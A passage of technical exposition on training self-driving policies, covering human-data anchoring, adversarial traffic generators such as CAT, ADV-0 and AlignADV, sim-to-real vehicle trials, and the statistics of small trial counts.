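Human recordings are the obvious source of human conventions, and Cornelisse and colleagues asked how few of them would do. They first trained a small imitation network, the anchor, on as little as 30 minutes of human driving. They then trained a self-play policy from scratch with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

loss = self-play loss + 0.075 · E[KL(τ‖π)]

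Here τ is the anchor's probability for each action in a given situation, π is the policy's, and E is the average over the situations the policy encounters. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of τ·ln(τ/π) over all actions. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows quickly when the policy almost never does something that the anchor often does. If the anchor waits at a junction half the time and the policy waits 1 per cent of the time, the divergence is about 1.6 and the penalty about 0.12.

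The anchor drives poorly on its own, and the 30-minute version completed only 37 per cent of test scenes without colliding or leaving the road. The policy learns to drive well through self-play, while the anchor makes its driving more like a human's. Apart from the anchor, the reward consisted only of 1 point for reaching the goal and a loss of 1 point for colliding or leaving the road. Copies of the policy drive the other cars in the first row of the table, and the other cars follow recorded human driving in the remaining rows.

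| | No human data | 30 minutes | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision, among copies | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Any collision, among recorded humans | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| At-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Reached the goal without incident | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

Training with half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 60 times as much data cut them no further. The remaining collisions were also milder. At-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 per cent of the total to 2.0 per cent. But the policy left the road more than twice as often, so with 30 minutes of data the share of trouble-free trips hardly changed. Most people would accept more trips over the kerb in exchange for fewer crashes with other people, but the collision rate alone does not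 show that trade-off.

The policy trained with human data was also more cautious. It kept longer gaps, cut in less often and gave way at junctions, and its average trip took 6.4 seconds instead of 3.8. Without human data, self-play had produced a policy that hurried through narrow gaps. Discounting rewards early arrival, and hurrying is fairly safe when the other cars are copies that reliably get out of the way. Training in traffic made up of learning agents therefore does not by itself make a policy careful.

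It is unclear how much the anchor would add to a system like Gigaflow. Gigaflow's reward has nine terms, including penalties for harsh braking and for driving the wrong way, and its drivers vary in temperament. The policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained had neither, so human data had more to correct. In the 200 most interactive scenes, even the policy trained with 30 minutes of human data caused a collision in 2.6 per cent of runs, compared with 4.9 per cent for the policy trained without any. The researchers propose adding blind drivers like Gigaflow's to make the policy more cautious, but have not yet tested this.

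The recorded human drivers in these tests could not react to the policy. A policy that waits where people usually wait will fit in with the recorded traffic, and probably with the same drivers on a real road. But a replay cannot show whether a real driver would understand what the policy was about to do, because recorded drivers cannot respond to it by hesitating, waving its car through or losing patience.

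## Experiments in which other cars try to cause a crash

Scripted cars brake for the ego vehicle, and copies of its policy learn to make room. In hostile traffic, a program instead checks how the current policy drives, then gives another car a path that is likely to make the policy fail. This training finds a policy's faults quickly, but researchers disagree about what the policy learns. It may learn to escape danger, or it may learn to hang back, in which case it will also drive slowly when no other car is trying to make it crash.

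### How a recorded scene becomes an attack

Zhang, Peng and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with Closed-loop Adversarial Training, known as CAT. Training starts from a recorded scene, in which the program picks one car near the ego vehicle. A forecasting network, built to predict where road users will go next, proposes several ways in which that car might continue. CAT scores each path by multiplying three probabilities:

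score = P(path | scene so far) × P(ego vehicle's path | other car's path, current policy) × P(collision | both paths)

The first factor is higher for paths that real drivers might take. The second depends on how the current policy drives, and the third depends on whether the two cars would touch.

Suppose that a car alongside the ego vehicle stays in its lane with probability 0.9, drifts across the line with probability 0.08 and swerves hard with probability 0.001. Suppose also that the ego vehicle, driven by the current policy, would never be hit in the first case, would be hit half the time in the second and always in the third. Multiplying the probability of each path by the probability of a collision gives scores of 0, 0.04 and 0.001. CAT selects the drift because the swerve, though certain to cause a collision, is too rare. The simulator then runs the scene with the car drifting, and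 the policy trains on the result. CAT repeats the selection as the policy changes.

During the run, the attacking car follows a fixed path whatever the ego vehicle does, so the policy can sometimes avoid a crash by driving differently from what the program predicted.

These attacks change where the cars are, while attacks on observations change only what the policy perceives, for example by making a parked car seem half a metre further from the road than it is. Most adversarial research on driving has targeted perception in this way, according to *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*. Attacks on observations test whether a small error in the input leads to a large error in the steering. Hostile traffic tests how the policy responds to a dangerous car that it perceives correctly, and a policy could pass either test and fail the other.

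### ADV-0 and attacks on the whole reward

CAT searches only for collisions, and its forecasting network stays fixed throughout training. ADV-0 updates its forecasting network during training and ranks paths by the policy's expected return, so an attack can succeed without a crash.

Because simulating every candidate path would take too long, ADV-0 compares each one with the policy's recent drives through the same scene and estimates how much progress the ego vehicle would make and whether the cars would overlap. In a check against full simulation, the most damaging path was among the estimate's top four in 84 per cent of cases. Estimating more than collisions seems to reduce crashes. Agents crashed in 27.0 per cent of test scenes when the estimate covered only collisions, in 25.4 per cent when it also covered progress, and in 24.0 per cent with the full estimate.

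ADV-0 also retrains the forecasting network, using preference learning, a technique better known from language models. The program takes two candidate paths for the same scene, A and B, of which A does the policy more harm. It then adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −log σ(β · [log(G(A)/G₀(A)) − log(G(B)/G₀(B))])

G is the probability the network now assigns to a path, G₀ is the probability it assigned before this retraining, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as A becomes more likely and B less likely than they were before retraining. A larger β keeps the network closer to the ordinary traffic it started from. Retraining raised the share of attacks with a critically short time-to-collision from 54 to 69 per cent, and the share of rare kinds of movement from 14 to 25 per cent.

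A theorem in the same paper connects this closeness to real driving. It sets a floor under the policy's return on the road:

J(real) ≥ J(under attack) − [√2 · γ · V_max / (1 − γ)] · √KL

V_max is the highest possible return, and KL is the divergence between the retrained network and the original, which the theorem assumes is a good model of real traffic. If γ is 0.99 and V_max is only 50, about what the agents earned in normal traffic, the divergence of 0.27 that the researchers measured after two million training steps puts the floor about 3,600 points below the return under attack. The theorem gives a reason to keep attacks close to normal traffic, but no useful guarantee of how an agent will do on a real road.

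The experiments ran in MetaDrive, a simulator that can rebuild scenes from Waymo's recordings. The researchers trained agents five times with each of six reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some agents trained only on the recordings, while others faced attacks generated by hand-written rules, CAT or ADV-0. One version of ADV-0 kept the forecasting network fixed. In the table, completion is the average share of the route the car covered. The figures are averages over the six algorithms, and each spread is the average standard deviation between the five runs.

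| Training traffic | Crashes, normal traffic | Completion, normal traffic | Crashes, ADV-0 attacks | Completion, ADV-0 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 20.9 ± 3.0% | 69.2 ± 3.5% | 37.4 ± 3.8% | 62.2 ± 3.8% |
| Hand-written attacks | 20.1 ± 1.8% | 68.2 ± 3.2% | 33.1 ± 2.1% | 63.7 ± 4.7% |
| CAT | 18.3 ± 2.6% | 72.0 ± 1.4% | 33.2 ± 4.3% | 66.0 ± 1.8% |
| ADV-0, fixed network | 16.7 ± 2.4% | 71.9 ± 2.0% | 31.7 ± 3.0% | 66.4 ± 1.8% |
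| ADV-0, retrained network | 15.9 ± 1.9% | 74.2 ± 1.1% | 28.9 ± 2.9% | 69.5 ± 1.1% |

Agents trained with the full system crashed least and got furthest in both kinds of traffic. Their crash rate in normal scenes was 5 percentage points lower than that of agents trained on recordings, and they covered 5 points more of the route. Retraining the network accounted for less than 1 point of the drop in crashes in normal traffic and nearly 3 points of the drop when other cars tried to cause a crash. It also lengthened a training run from 4.5 hours to 5.9. A run with CAT took 4.0 hours.

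### Unfamiliar attackers

A policy could do well in the last two columns just by learning patterns in ADV-0's attacks, so the researchers also tested every group against attacks from other generators. One of these was SAGE, which Nie, Mei and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. Its users can adjust the attacks after the generator has finished training. The table gives the percentage of scenes with a crash.

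| Training traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Hand-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 37.4 ± 3.8 | 36.8 ± 3.7 | 33.9 ± 4.0 | 31.0 ± 3.4 |
| Hand-written attacks | 33.1 ± 2.1 | 31.1 ± 2.0 | 31.2 ± 1.9 | 27.9 ± 1.6 |
| CAT | 33.2 ± 4.3 | 31.3 ± 3.2 | 30.7 ± 2.5 | 26.1 ± 3.4 |
| ADV-0, retrained network | 28.9 ± 2.9 | 27.1 ± 2.5 | 26.3 ± 2.5 | 21.7 ± 2.1 |

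Training with ADV-0 or CAT also reduced crashes against attacks not used in training. Compared with training on recordings, ADV-0 training cut crashes by 8.5 points against its own attacks and by 7.6 to 9.7 points against the other three. CAT training cut them by 5.5 points against its own attacks and by 3.2 to 4.9 points against the others. The difference between familiar and unfamiliar attacks is small in these averages, although the paper describes the older methods as often strong against their own attacks and weaker against unfamiliar ones.

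However, all four attackers redirect cars in the same kind of short recorded scene, so a policy that copes with them has faced only one general type of danger. None of them tests how the policy would deal with a closed lane or a wreck around a bend.

The researchers also tested the agents on real risky scenes from Waymo's recordings, including some in which two road users came within 0.4 seconds of a collision. The other cars could react to the agent. Agents trained on ordinary recordings had a near miss in 89.5 per cent of these scenes, compared with 83.0 per cent after CAT training, 74.5 per cent after training on hand-written attacks and 63.5 per cent after ADV-0 training. The ADV-0 agents' shortest time-to-collision averaged 0.99 seconds, compared with 0.59 for agents trained on recordings, and they changed their acceleration less abruptly. By these measures, training against hostile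 cars made agents more cautious, in that they detected danger earlier.

### How strong an attack should be

SAGE's adjustable attacks are useful because an attack can be too strong to learn from. In ADV-0, the temperature τ sets the strength. If one path lowers the policy's return by 0.2 points more than another, ADV-0 is about seven times as likely to choose it at τ = 0.1, but only 4 per cent more likely at τ = 5.

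Agents did best when the temperature was 0.1. They did worse when it was close to zero and the program always chose the most harmful path, probably because the attacks overwhelmed them early in training. They also did worse at a temperature of 5, where the program chose among the paths almost regardless of harm.

That last result helps to show that variety alone does not account for the whole gain from hostile training. Every altered path gives the agent a new scene, and experiments with scripted and self-play traffic found that more varied scenes produce better drivers. But at a temperature of 5, agents still got varied scenes but faced much less hostility, and their results were worse.

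### AlignADV and solvable attacks

AlignADV, from Mei and colleagues, also builds on CAT. It changes which attacks the generator produces and how often the policy meets each scene.

To change the attacks, the researchers had a scripted expert drive against 32 candidate paths in each scene. They then retrained the generator with the same preference formula as ADV-0, but for nearly the opposite purpose. In AlignADV, the expert survived path A but not path B. If the expert failed against every path, A is one that let it get further along its route than B did.

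This retraining cut the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, out of about 15,400. The shortest time-to-collision still averaged 0.58 seconds, so the attacks left as little time to react as before. But only 4 per cent of the paths were unsolvable to begin with. CAT probably picks them more often, because it looks for collisions, but the researchers do not report how often they occurred in its training. If they were rare in training too, we can learn little from CAT's results about how unsolvable attacks affect a policy.

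The expert's limitations also affect which attacks remain after this process. It brakes for a threatening car in front or to the side, and accelerates away from one behind if the road ahead is clear, but it always steers along its planned lane. An attack that only a swerve could avoid therefore counts as unsolvable, and retraining makes such attacks rarer. As a result, the policy may get plenty of practice at braking but very little at swerving.

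To schedule scenes, a second network predicts the probability p that the current policy will get through a given scene. Its inputs include the policy's responses to 149 standard situations, the policy's intended actions in the scene, and estimates of how good those actions are. The training program samples scenes in proportion to 1 − p, so a scene with a predicted success rate of 20 per cent comes up eight times as often as one with 90 per cent. The predictions are right 73 per cent of the time. Leaving out the 149 standard situations lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, although Mei and colleagues call them essential.

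Under this rule, the scenes that the policy is most likely to fail come up most often. An unsolvable scene would therefore dominate training, so the schedule needs solvable attacks. The chance of generating a new attack also rises during training, from zero at the start to 90 per cent at the halfway point.

### Separating solvability from scheduling

Mei and colleagues also used MetaDrive, with 382 Waymo scenes for training and 98 for testing. They trained all their agents with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous steering and braking. The first three rows of the table all use random sampling and differ only in the attacks. The last four all use solvable attacks and differ only in how the program chose scenes.

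| Attacks and sampling | Crashes, normal traffic | Completion, normal traffic | Crashes, hostile traffic | Completion, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks, random | 18.7 ± 2.7% | 73.7 ± 2.0% | 40.3 ± 1.5% | 65.8 ± 1.1% |
| CAT, random | 16.0 ± 1.3% | 75.7 ± 1.5% | 35.8 ± 2.0% | 67.7 ± 2.4% |
| Solvable, random | 14.8 ± 2.6% | 77.8 ± 1.1% | 33.3 ± 1.3% | 70.1 ± 1.5% |
| Solvable, by fixed difficulty score | 14.7 ± 2.3% | 74.5 ± 2.4% | 35.5 ± 4.4% | 66.2 ± 3.7% |
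| Solvable, by past results | 14.9 ± 1.1% | 77.1 ± 0.7% | 35.0 ± 1.9% | 69.2 ± 1.3% |
| Solvable, by predicted success | 11.8 ± 1.8% | 79.3 ± 1.5% | 31.4 ± 3.5% | 71.7 ± 1.9% |

Making the attacks solvable raised completion by about 2 points in both kinds of traffic. It also lowered crashes in normal traffic by 1.2 points, but that is about one test scene and well within the variation between runs. Sampling by predicted success then lowered those crashes by another 3 points. Solvable attacks therefore seem to have mainly improved completion, while sampling by predicted success mainly reduced crashes in normal traffic. This conclusion is tentative because there were only 98 test scenes and the results varied so much between runs.

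Mei and colleagues did not test the schedule with CAT's unrestricted attacks, so the table cannot show whether scheduling would backfire if the attacks did not have to be solvable, as the schedule's sampling rule suggests. They also do not state which generator produced the hostile test scenes. If it was AlignADV's own, the last two columns measure performance against a familiar attacker, and only the ADV-0 experiments provide evidence that the gains carry over to other attackers.

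AlignADV reports needing up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than CAT. CAT needed 950,002 steps to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16 per cent, while the full AlignADV system needed 564,274. With solvable attacks alone, the reduction was 27.1 per cent. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the target. CAT's final crash rate was 15.95 per cent, so it only just reached the target before training ended at a million steps. A slightly easier target might have shown a much smaller gap. When the target was a completion rate above 75 per cent, the reduction was 32.1 per cent.

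The count also covers only the driving policy's own training. The prediction network had to learn from the drives of earlier policies, saved at different stages, and it uses two already trained expert policies. A team starting from scratch would have to do that work first.

### Skill or timidity

Mei and colleagues argue that unsolvable attacks make policies timid, and they cite a 2026 paper by Feng, Zhu and colleagues, *Breaking Through Safety Performance Stagnation in Autonomous Vehicles with Dense Learning*, as support. University of Michigan Engineering's account of the research describes a broader problem, which Henry Liu, director of the university's Mcity test centre, calls the seesaw problem. Engineers train a network to fix one fault, and later another appears, sometimes of a completely new kind. The team reports that adding near misses to the training data improved safety performance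 by 90 per cent in tests at Mcity. The account gives no figure for speed or progress in normal traffic, so it supports the claim that training on failures can have side effects but doesn't show that timid driving is one of them.

The two MetaDrive studies did measure progress, and most of their results suggest that the agents became more skilled rather than just more cautious. In normal traffic, CAT's agents covered 2.0 percentage points more of the route than agents trained on recordings in one study, and 2.8 points more in the other. ADV-0's agents also covered more with all six algorithms. With TD3, they were somewhat bolder than CAT's agents, completing more of the route (78.7 per cent compared with 75.5) but crashing in more of the normal scenes (18.7 per cent compared with 16.0).

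Completion is an imperfect measure, though, because it can rise either when a car drives further in the time allowed or when it avoids a crash that would have cut its journey short. An overly cautious policy could therefore raise its completion by crashing less, even if it drove very slowly in every other scene.

Mei and colleagues' results limit how far this could have happened. If every crash ended the drive, on average halfway along the route, then the drives without a crash covered about 79 per cent of the route after training on recordings, 81 per cent after CAT and 83 per cent after AlignADV. The assumption least favourable to hostile training is that every crash happened before the car had covered any distance. The figures then become 90.6, 90.1 and 89.9 per cent, so even in this case hostile training reduced progress in crash-free drives by less than 1 percentage point.

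This would miss some kinds of timidity. Each scene allows only eight seconds of driving, so a few seconds' hesitation can lower the completion rate, but a standoff at a narrow gap would need far more time. Neither study reports how long the agents waited at junctions or what gaps they accepted in normal traffic.

Progress fell in a few cases. With one of the six algorithms, PPO, agents trained on hand-written attacks completed 60.8 per cent of the route in normal traffic, compared with 69.7 per cent for those trained on recordings. Their crash rate was 21.0 per cent, against 22.9 per cent. They made much less progress and were only slightly safer, as the theory of timid driving predicts. With the other five algorithms, the same attacks changed completion by less than 2 points, and completion rose with four of them.

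AlignADV's fixed difficulty score had a similar effect. Choosing training scenes by this score, rather than at random from the same solvable attacks, lowered completion in normal traffic from 77.8 to 74.5 per cent and left the crash rate almost unchanged. Both methods used the same attack generator, so unsolvable attacks cannot explain the loss. A poor choice of training scenes can evidently reduce progress by itself, perhaps because the policy keeps training on scenes that no longer suit it.

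ADV-0 reports one direct sign of slower driving. After being retrained with its attacks, PlanTF and SMART, two existing planners that had learned from recorded driving, lost more points for departing from a target speed of 10 m/s. For PlanTF, the penalty grew from 0.54 to 0.64 points. The paper interprets the larger penalties as a more conservative choice of speed.

But the penalty applies to driving too fast as well as too slowly, and the same planner's score for forward progress rose by 16 per cent, from 14.2 to 16.5. A planner that had become slower overall would be unlikely to make more progress. It probably varied its speed more, braking harder near danger and driving faster elsewhere. In normal traffic, PlanTF's completion rose slightly, from 72.7 to 73.8 per cent, and its crash rate fell from 22.0 to 19.9 per cent.

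### Inexperienced agents

The agents in all these experiments had very little practice. They trained for a million steps at ten per second, or about 28 hours of driving, whereas Gigaflow's policy trained for 9,500 years. Even the best AlignADV agent crashed in 11.8 per cent of normal scenes. Gigaflow's crash rate was far lower in Waymax, which also uses Waymo's recordings, but the simulators and the selection of scenes differ too much for an exact comparison.

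The difference in experience matters to the dispute because an agent that crashes in one ordinary scene out of eight still has basic avoidance to learn, so an attack that forces it to practise braking can improve both its safety and its progress. A policy that already handles ordinary traffic well has less to gain from the same attack, and any loss of progress from hostile training is more likely to show in such a policy. Neither MetaDrive study trained one.

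## Trials on physical vehicles

All the results so far come from simulation. On a real car, the same policy has to handle the reality gap, meaning the differences between simulation and the real world in perception, vehicle dynamics and the behaviour of other people.

### Perception, dynamics and people

Object-level simulators assume perfect perception. On a real road, separate software has to locate other cars using cameras, radar or laser scanners, and it can miss a car or detect it late. At 50 km/h, detecting a wreck one second late leaves 14 metres less to stop in. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a policy can lose this way. They replaced the simulator's exact overhead map with one computed from a single forward-facing camera, which covered only about 20 metres of road ahead. In 200 test frames, the area that both maps marked as vehicles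 was less than 1 per cent of the area that at least one of them marked as vehicles.

Vehicle dynamics are another source of error, because a real car responds differently from a simulated one to the same command. If the brakes respond 0.3 seconds later than they did in training, a car travelling at 50 km/h goes another 4 metres before it starts to slow. If a wet road lowers the car's maximum deceleration from 8 to 5 m/s², stopping from 50 km/h takes 19 metres instead of 12.

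Engineers can design the system so that the policy doesn't have to handle much of this. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the policy drives a virtual car, and a separate controller keeps the real car close to the virtual one. *MILER* (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method on unstructured terrain and also converts camera and laser data into the kind of overhead map that the policy trained on.

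Other people's reactions are harder to reproduce. When the ego vehicle edges into a lane, a real driver might slow down, speed up to close the gap, or hesitate until both cars have stopped. Staged trials rarely test this because the person driving the other car is usually following instructions.

### A roundabout at one twenty-fifth scale

In *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of preparing a policy for the real world. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on model cars in the University of Delaware's Scaled Smart City. A motion-capture system tracked every car, so the trial tested dynamics and delays but hardly tested perception.

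Two groups of cars approached a roundabout, two to five from the north and two to eight from the west. The policy set the acceleration of the first car in each group, and IDM controlled the cars behind. The reward favoured speed and penalised standing still, crawling, jerky driving and speeding, but had no term for collisions.

The researchers trained seven policies. They trained one without disturbances and three with Gaussian noise (random errors drawn from a bell curve) in the policy's observations, its commands or both. They trained the last three against an adversary, a second network whose reward was the negative of the policy's and which could alter the same inputs and outputs within limits. This adversary is more like the attacks on observations mentioned earlier than like hostile traffic, because no simulated driver behaved aggressively.

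In the scaled city, the researchers delayed the release of each group by a random time of up to one second in the west and up to four seconds in the north.

| Training | Trials | Average travel time | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM cars only, no learned policy | 47 | 23.6 s | 0 |
| No disturbance | 32 | 22.8 s | 0 |
| Gaussian noise in observations | 18 | 23.0 s | 0 |
| Gaussian noise in commands | 37 | 23.1 s | 0 |
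| Gaussian noise in both | 26 | 25.8 s | 0 |
| Adversary altering observations | 26 | 21.4 s | 10 |
| Adversary altering commands | 23 | 22.1 s | 0 |
| Adversary altering both | 29 | 22.1 s | 0 |

Gaussian noise in both places produced an overcautious policy. The leading car from the west held back so much that trips took 9 per cent longer than when no car used a learned policy. The three policies trained against an adversary were bolder, and all were faster than the policy trained without disturbances. However, the one trained against an adversary that altered only observations accelerated so hard that the two cars it controlled repeatedly crashed into each other.

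This is the opposite of the timidity that critics of adversarial training fear, and the reward probably explains it. The adversary earned reward mainly by slowing traffic, so the policy learned to resist delay, and the reward did not account for crashes. Chalaki and colleagues conclude that adversarial training transfers considerably better than Gaussian noise. That is true of travel time, but ten crashes in 26 trials are a poor result for a method meant to make policies robust.

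The researchers also trained only one policy by each method, so some of the differences may be due to chance in training. In an earlier experiment in a similar scaled roundabout, noise in both observations and commands shortened trips by 5 per cent compared with no noise, according to *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024). In the later experiment, the same kind of noise lengthened them by 13 per cent.

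### Overtaking with a full-size car

Trials on full-size cars also test perception. Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021) built the simulator in *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* from about 30 minutes of video from an indoor garage and an hour from rural roads. The simulator shifts each recorded image to show what the camera would have seen from a slightly different position, then adds virtual cars with matching light and colour. The policy received only these images and controlled only the steering. Its network had a memory so it could track another car's movement over time.

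The researchers trained policies to follow another car and to overtake one. They tested following only in simulation, in 100 episodes. For overtaking, the policy drove a Lexus at about 15 km/h, without further training, on a test track it had not been trained on. The car tried to overtake 63 times in two hours of autonomous driving, and the safety driver had to intervene in three of those attempts.

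All three interventions happened during the Lexus's 30 attempts to pass a moving car, and none during its 33 attempts to pass a stationary one. All three were also among the 31 attempts to pass on the right, with none among the 32 on the left. The researchers suspect that the camera had shifted slightly since they calibrated it. A one-degree error in the camera's angle shifts the apparent position of an object five metres ahead by about 9 centimetres.

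In one failure, the Lexus cut back in before it had fully passed the other car. The other car had left the camera's view, and at such a low speed it stayed out of view for longer than the network's memory lasted. The researchers suggest adding side cameras.

Moving cars may well be harder to pass, but three failures are too few to show this. If the failures had been spread at random among the 63 attempts, all three would have involved a moving car about 10 per cent of the time.

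The safety driver intervened in 4.8 per cent of attempts on the track. In simulation, a car driven by the same kind of policy touched the other car in 12.9 per cent of garage episodes and 16.7 per cent of rural ones. The lower rate on the track doesn't mean that the real task was easier, because the simulator counted any contact between the two cars' outlines as an intervention, whereas the safety driver decided when to take over. The starting positions also differed.

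Neither the training nor the track test included staged crashes or aggressive drivers. The trial is good evidence that a policy can learn from edited video to steer around a real car, but it provides no evidence on whether training with dangerous traffic helps on the road.

### A van, a parked car and a stop sign

Huang and colleagues used a policy trained in CARLA to drive a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin. Their system converts the view from one forward-facing camera into an overhead map like the one in CARLA. It also converts the policy's output, a path curvature and a target speed, into steering, throttle and brake commands for the particular vehicle. Calibrating the van took about half an hour and required no driving data for training.

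Before the road trial, the researchers measured in simulation how much these conversions reduced the policy's performance. With CARLA's exact map and direct control, the policy completed 57 per cent of test routes. With the new control system and the exact map, it completed 37 per cent. With the new control system and the camera-based map, it completed 27 per cent after further training on that map. A policy given the camera-based map without this training completed 20 per cent. These figures are rough because they come from only ten routes, but they show that control and perception can each substantially reduce a policy's performance.

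On 23 December 2025, the van made 20 attempts at each of three staged scenes, with two policies taking turns driving. In training, both policies received rewards based on how well the camera image matched written descriptions of safe and unsafe driving. One also received a risk-based reward, for which a large vision-language model judged the danger whenever a hazard was in view. Neither policy needed the vision-language model to drive the van. The table shows how many attempts succeeded without help from the safety driver.

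| Scene | With risk-based reward | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Following a car that varies its speed | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a parked car and traffic cones | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Stopping at a stop sign, with a pedestrian near the crossing | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Most failures at the stop sign were failures to yield, with the safety driver taking over in 4 attempts by the first policy and 16 by the second. In one other attempt by the first policy and two by the second, the van stayed safe but did not finish in time, which the researchers attribute to indecision or excessive caution.

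Both policies used the same conversion software, so the difference probably comes from their training rewards. This fits the earlier point that the reward can affect a policy's caution as much as the training traffic does. However, the trial tested only one policy per reward on the van, so luck in training could also explain the difference. The difference in the car-following scene is small enough to be due to chance.

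Some of the van's caution also came from its safety system, which limited its speed to 15 km/h. When the researchers replayed camera footage of the stop-sign scene to the better policy, its requested speed averaged 32.4 km/h before it detected the hazard and 30.0 km/h afterwards. A replay can't show how the van would have slowed in a continuous drive, but a reduction of 2.4 km/h would be too small if a pedestrian were at the crossing.

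The trial included a parked car and cones, which resemble a simple accident scene, but no staged crashes, aggressive cut-ins or tailgaters. The roads had one lane and were straight or gently curved. The same policy completed at most 10 per cent of routes in CARLA towns other than the one it trained in, so Huang and colleagues treat the van's success as evidence about perception and dynamics, not about unfamiliar or complicated traffic.

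### Reconstructed roads and learned world models

Another way to narrow the perception gap is to train on images that look like those from a real camera. An early example is *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018), in which a network learned to translate between simulated and real images. The resulting policy averaged 3 kilometres between interventions on a real lane-following task and drove on public urban roads in the United Kingdom.

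More recent systems build the simulator from recordings. Some reconstruct the recorded street and render it from new positions. Others use a learned world model, a network that predicts what the car's sensors would record next. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) tried both methods and put the resulting policies in a driver-assistance system on real roads. The policies learned to imitate human decisions in situations that their own driving led to, so unlike policies trained by ordinary imitation, they practiced recovering from their mistakes.

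*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines imitation with reinforcement learning. One network, trained on 50,000 hours of human driving, proposes paths, and a second learns to choose among them. The main simulator shifts an overhead grid of features, computed from recorded video, to match the car's new position, and renders no images. This is fast, but the other vehicles still replay their recorded paths.

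For training, the researchers selected clips in which the original planner, trained only by imitation, risked a collision or drove too slowly. In 512 dangerous test clips, the new planner had a collision in 23.4 per cent, compared with 53.3 per cent for the original. In another 512 clips chosen to test progress, it covered the full assigned distance in 73.6 per cent, compared with 51.6 per cent for the original.

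That result depended on the mix of training clips. Policies trained only on the dangerous clips avoided more collisions but made less progress, while those trained only on the slow clips did the reverse. An intermediate version, in which the researchers had adjusted the first network but not yet trained the second, collided in 28.7 per cent of the dangerous clips but covered the full distance in only 39.1 per cent of the others. Abdelhamid and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their motorway experiments.

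Gao and colleagues then tested their system on a real vehicle in complex urban traffic. They report better "perceived safety" and smoother driving, but do not give the distance driven or the number of takeovers. The dangerous clips were used in training, and the description of the road test does not mention any crashes or aggressive drivers. The test therefore cannot confirm that the reduction in simulated collisions carried over to real traffic.

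Learned world models could in principle make the other drivers react, if they have learned how people respond. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), published in November, describes a simulator in which the driving policy proposes a path and the model returns the next situation and a reward. Small prediction errors can build up, which limits how far ahead a policy can usefully train. In *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (2026), each imagined episode lasted only three seconds, too short for a standoff at a narrow gap to develop. The policy then trained further in CARLA, and the physical trial used a small guided vehicle instead of a car.

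### Policies in real traffic

The system in *DriveZero* addresses all three parts of the reality gap during training. Xiaomi's researchers mixed recorded outputs of the car's perception software into the simulator's cleaner data to prepare the policy for imperfect perception. They also used extensive domain randomisation, and they used self-play to make the other cars react more naturally.

They then put the policy on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a city road with dense traffic. This tests perception, dynamics and human behaviour together, which staged scenes cannot do. The demonstration shows that a policy trained largely by self-play can drive in dense traffic, but the account of it gives no distance, number of takeovers or list of hazards, so we cannot tell how often the policy would need help there.

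*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* describes a much larger experiment in November 2022, which put learned controllers on 100 vehicles on the I-24 motorway in Nashville. The vehicles drove among human drivers, but the experiment aimed to smooth traffic flow and was not designed to test emergency responses.

Driving agents can also train on a real car instead of in a simulator. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) describes a policy that learned on a vehicle while a person stood ready to take over. After about 50,000 steps, the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other cars, and the takeover rate jumped. By 80,000 steps, the car could complete its training route unaided. The researchers did not train a second car on an empty route for comparison, so it is unclear whether meeting other road users made the policy more cautious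 or robust elsewhere. Extending this kind of training to real crashes would be too dangerous.

### Why a few successful trials prove little

When Wang and colleagues' Lexus passed a stationary car 33 times without an intervention, its observed failure rate was zero. The true rate could still be considerable. If each attempt fails with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of no failures in n attempts is

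(1 − p)ⁿ.

The largest p that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. For the 33 attempts, the bound is about 9 per cent, so a failure rate of one in every eleven or twelve attempts cannot be ruled out. In the scaled city, the policy trained against an adversary that altered both observations and commands had no crashes in 29 trials, and the policy trained without disturbances had none in 32. The bounds are about 10 and 9 per cent respectively, so the crash counts do not show which policy was safer.

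Showing that a policy fails in fewer than one encounter out of 10,000 takes 30,000 encounters without a failure. If human drivers have one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometres, as in the estimate quoted earlier, a car would have to drive 2.4 million kilometres without such a crash to show by the same rule that it does better. That would take 48,000 hours at 50 km/h.

Comparing two training methods is even harder. Suppose a policy trained without aggressive drivers fails in 1 per cent of dangerous cut-ins and one trained with them fails in 0.5 per cent. An experiment would need roughly 4,700 cut-ins with each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, whereas the trials in Madison had 20 attempts per scene.

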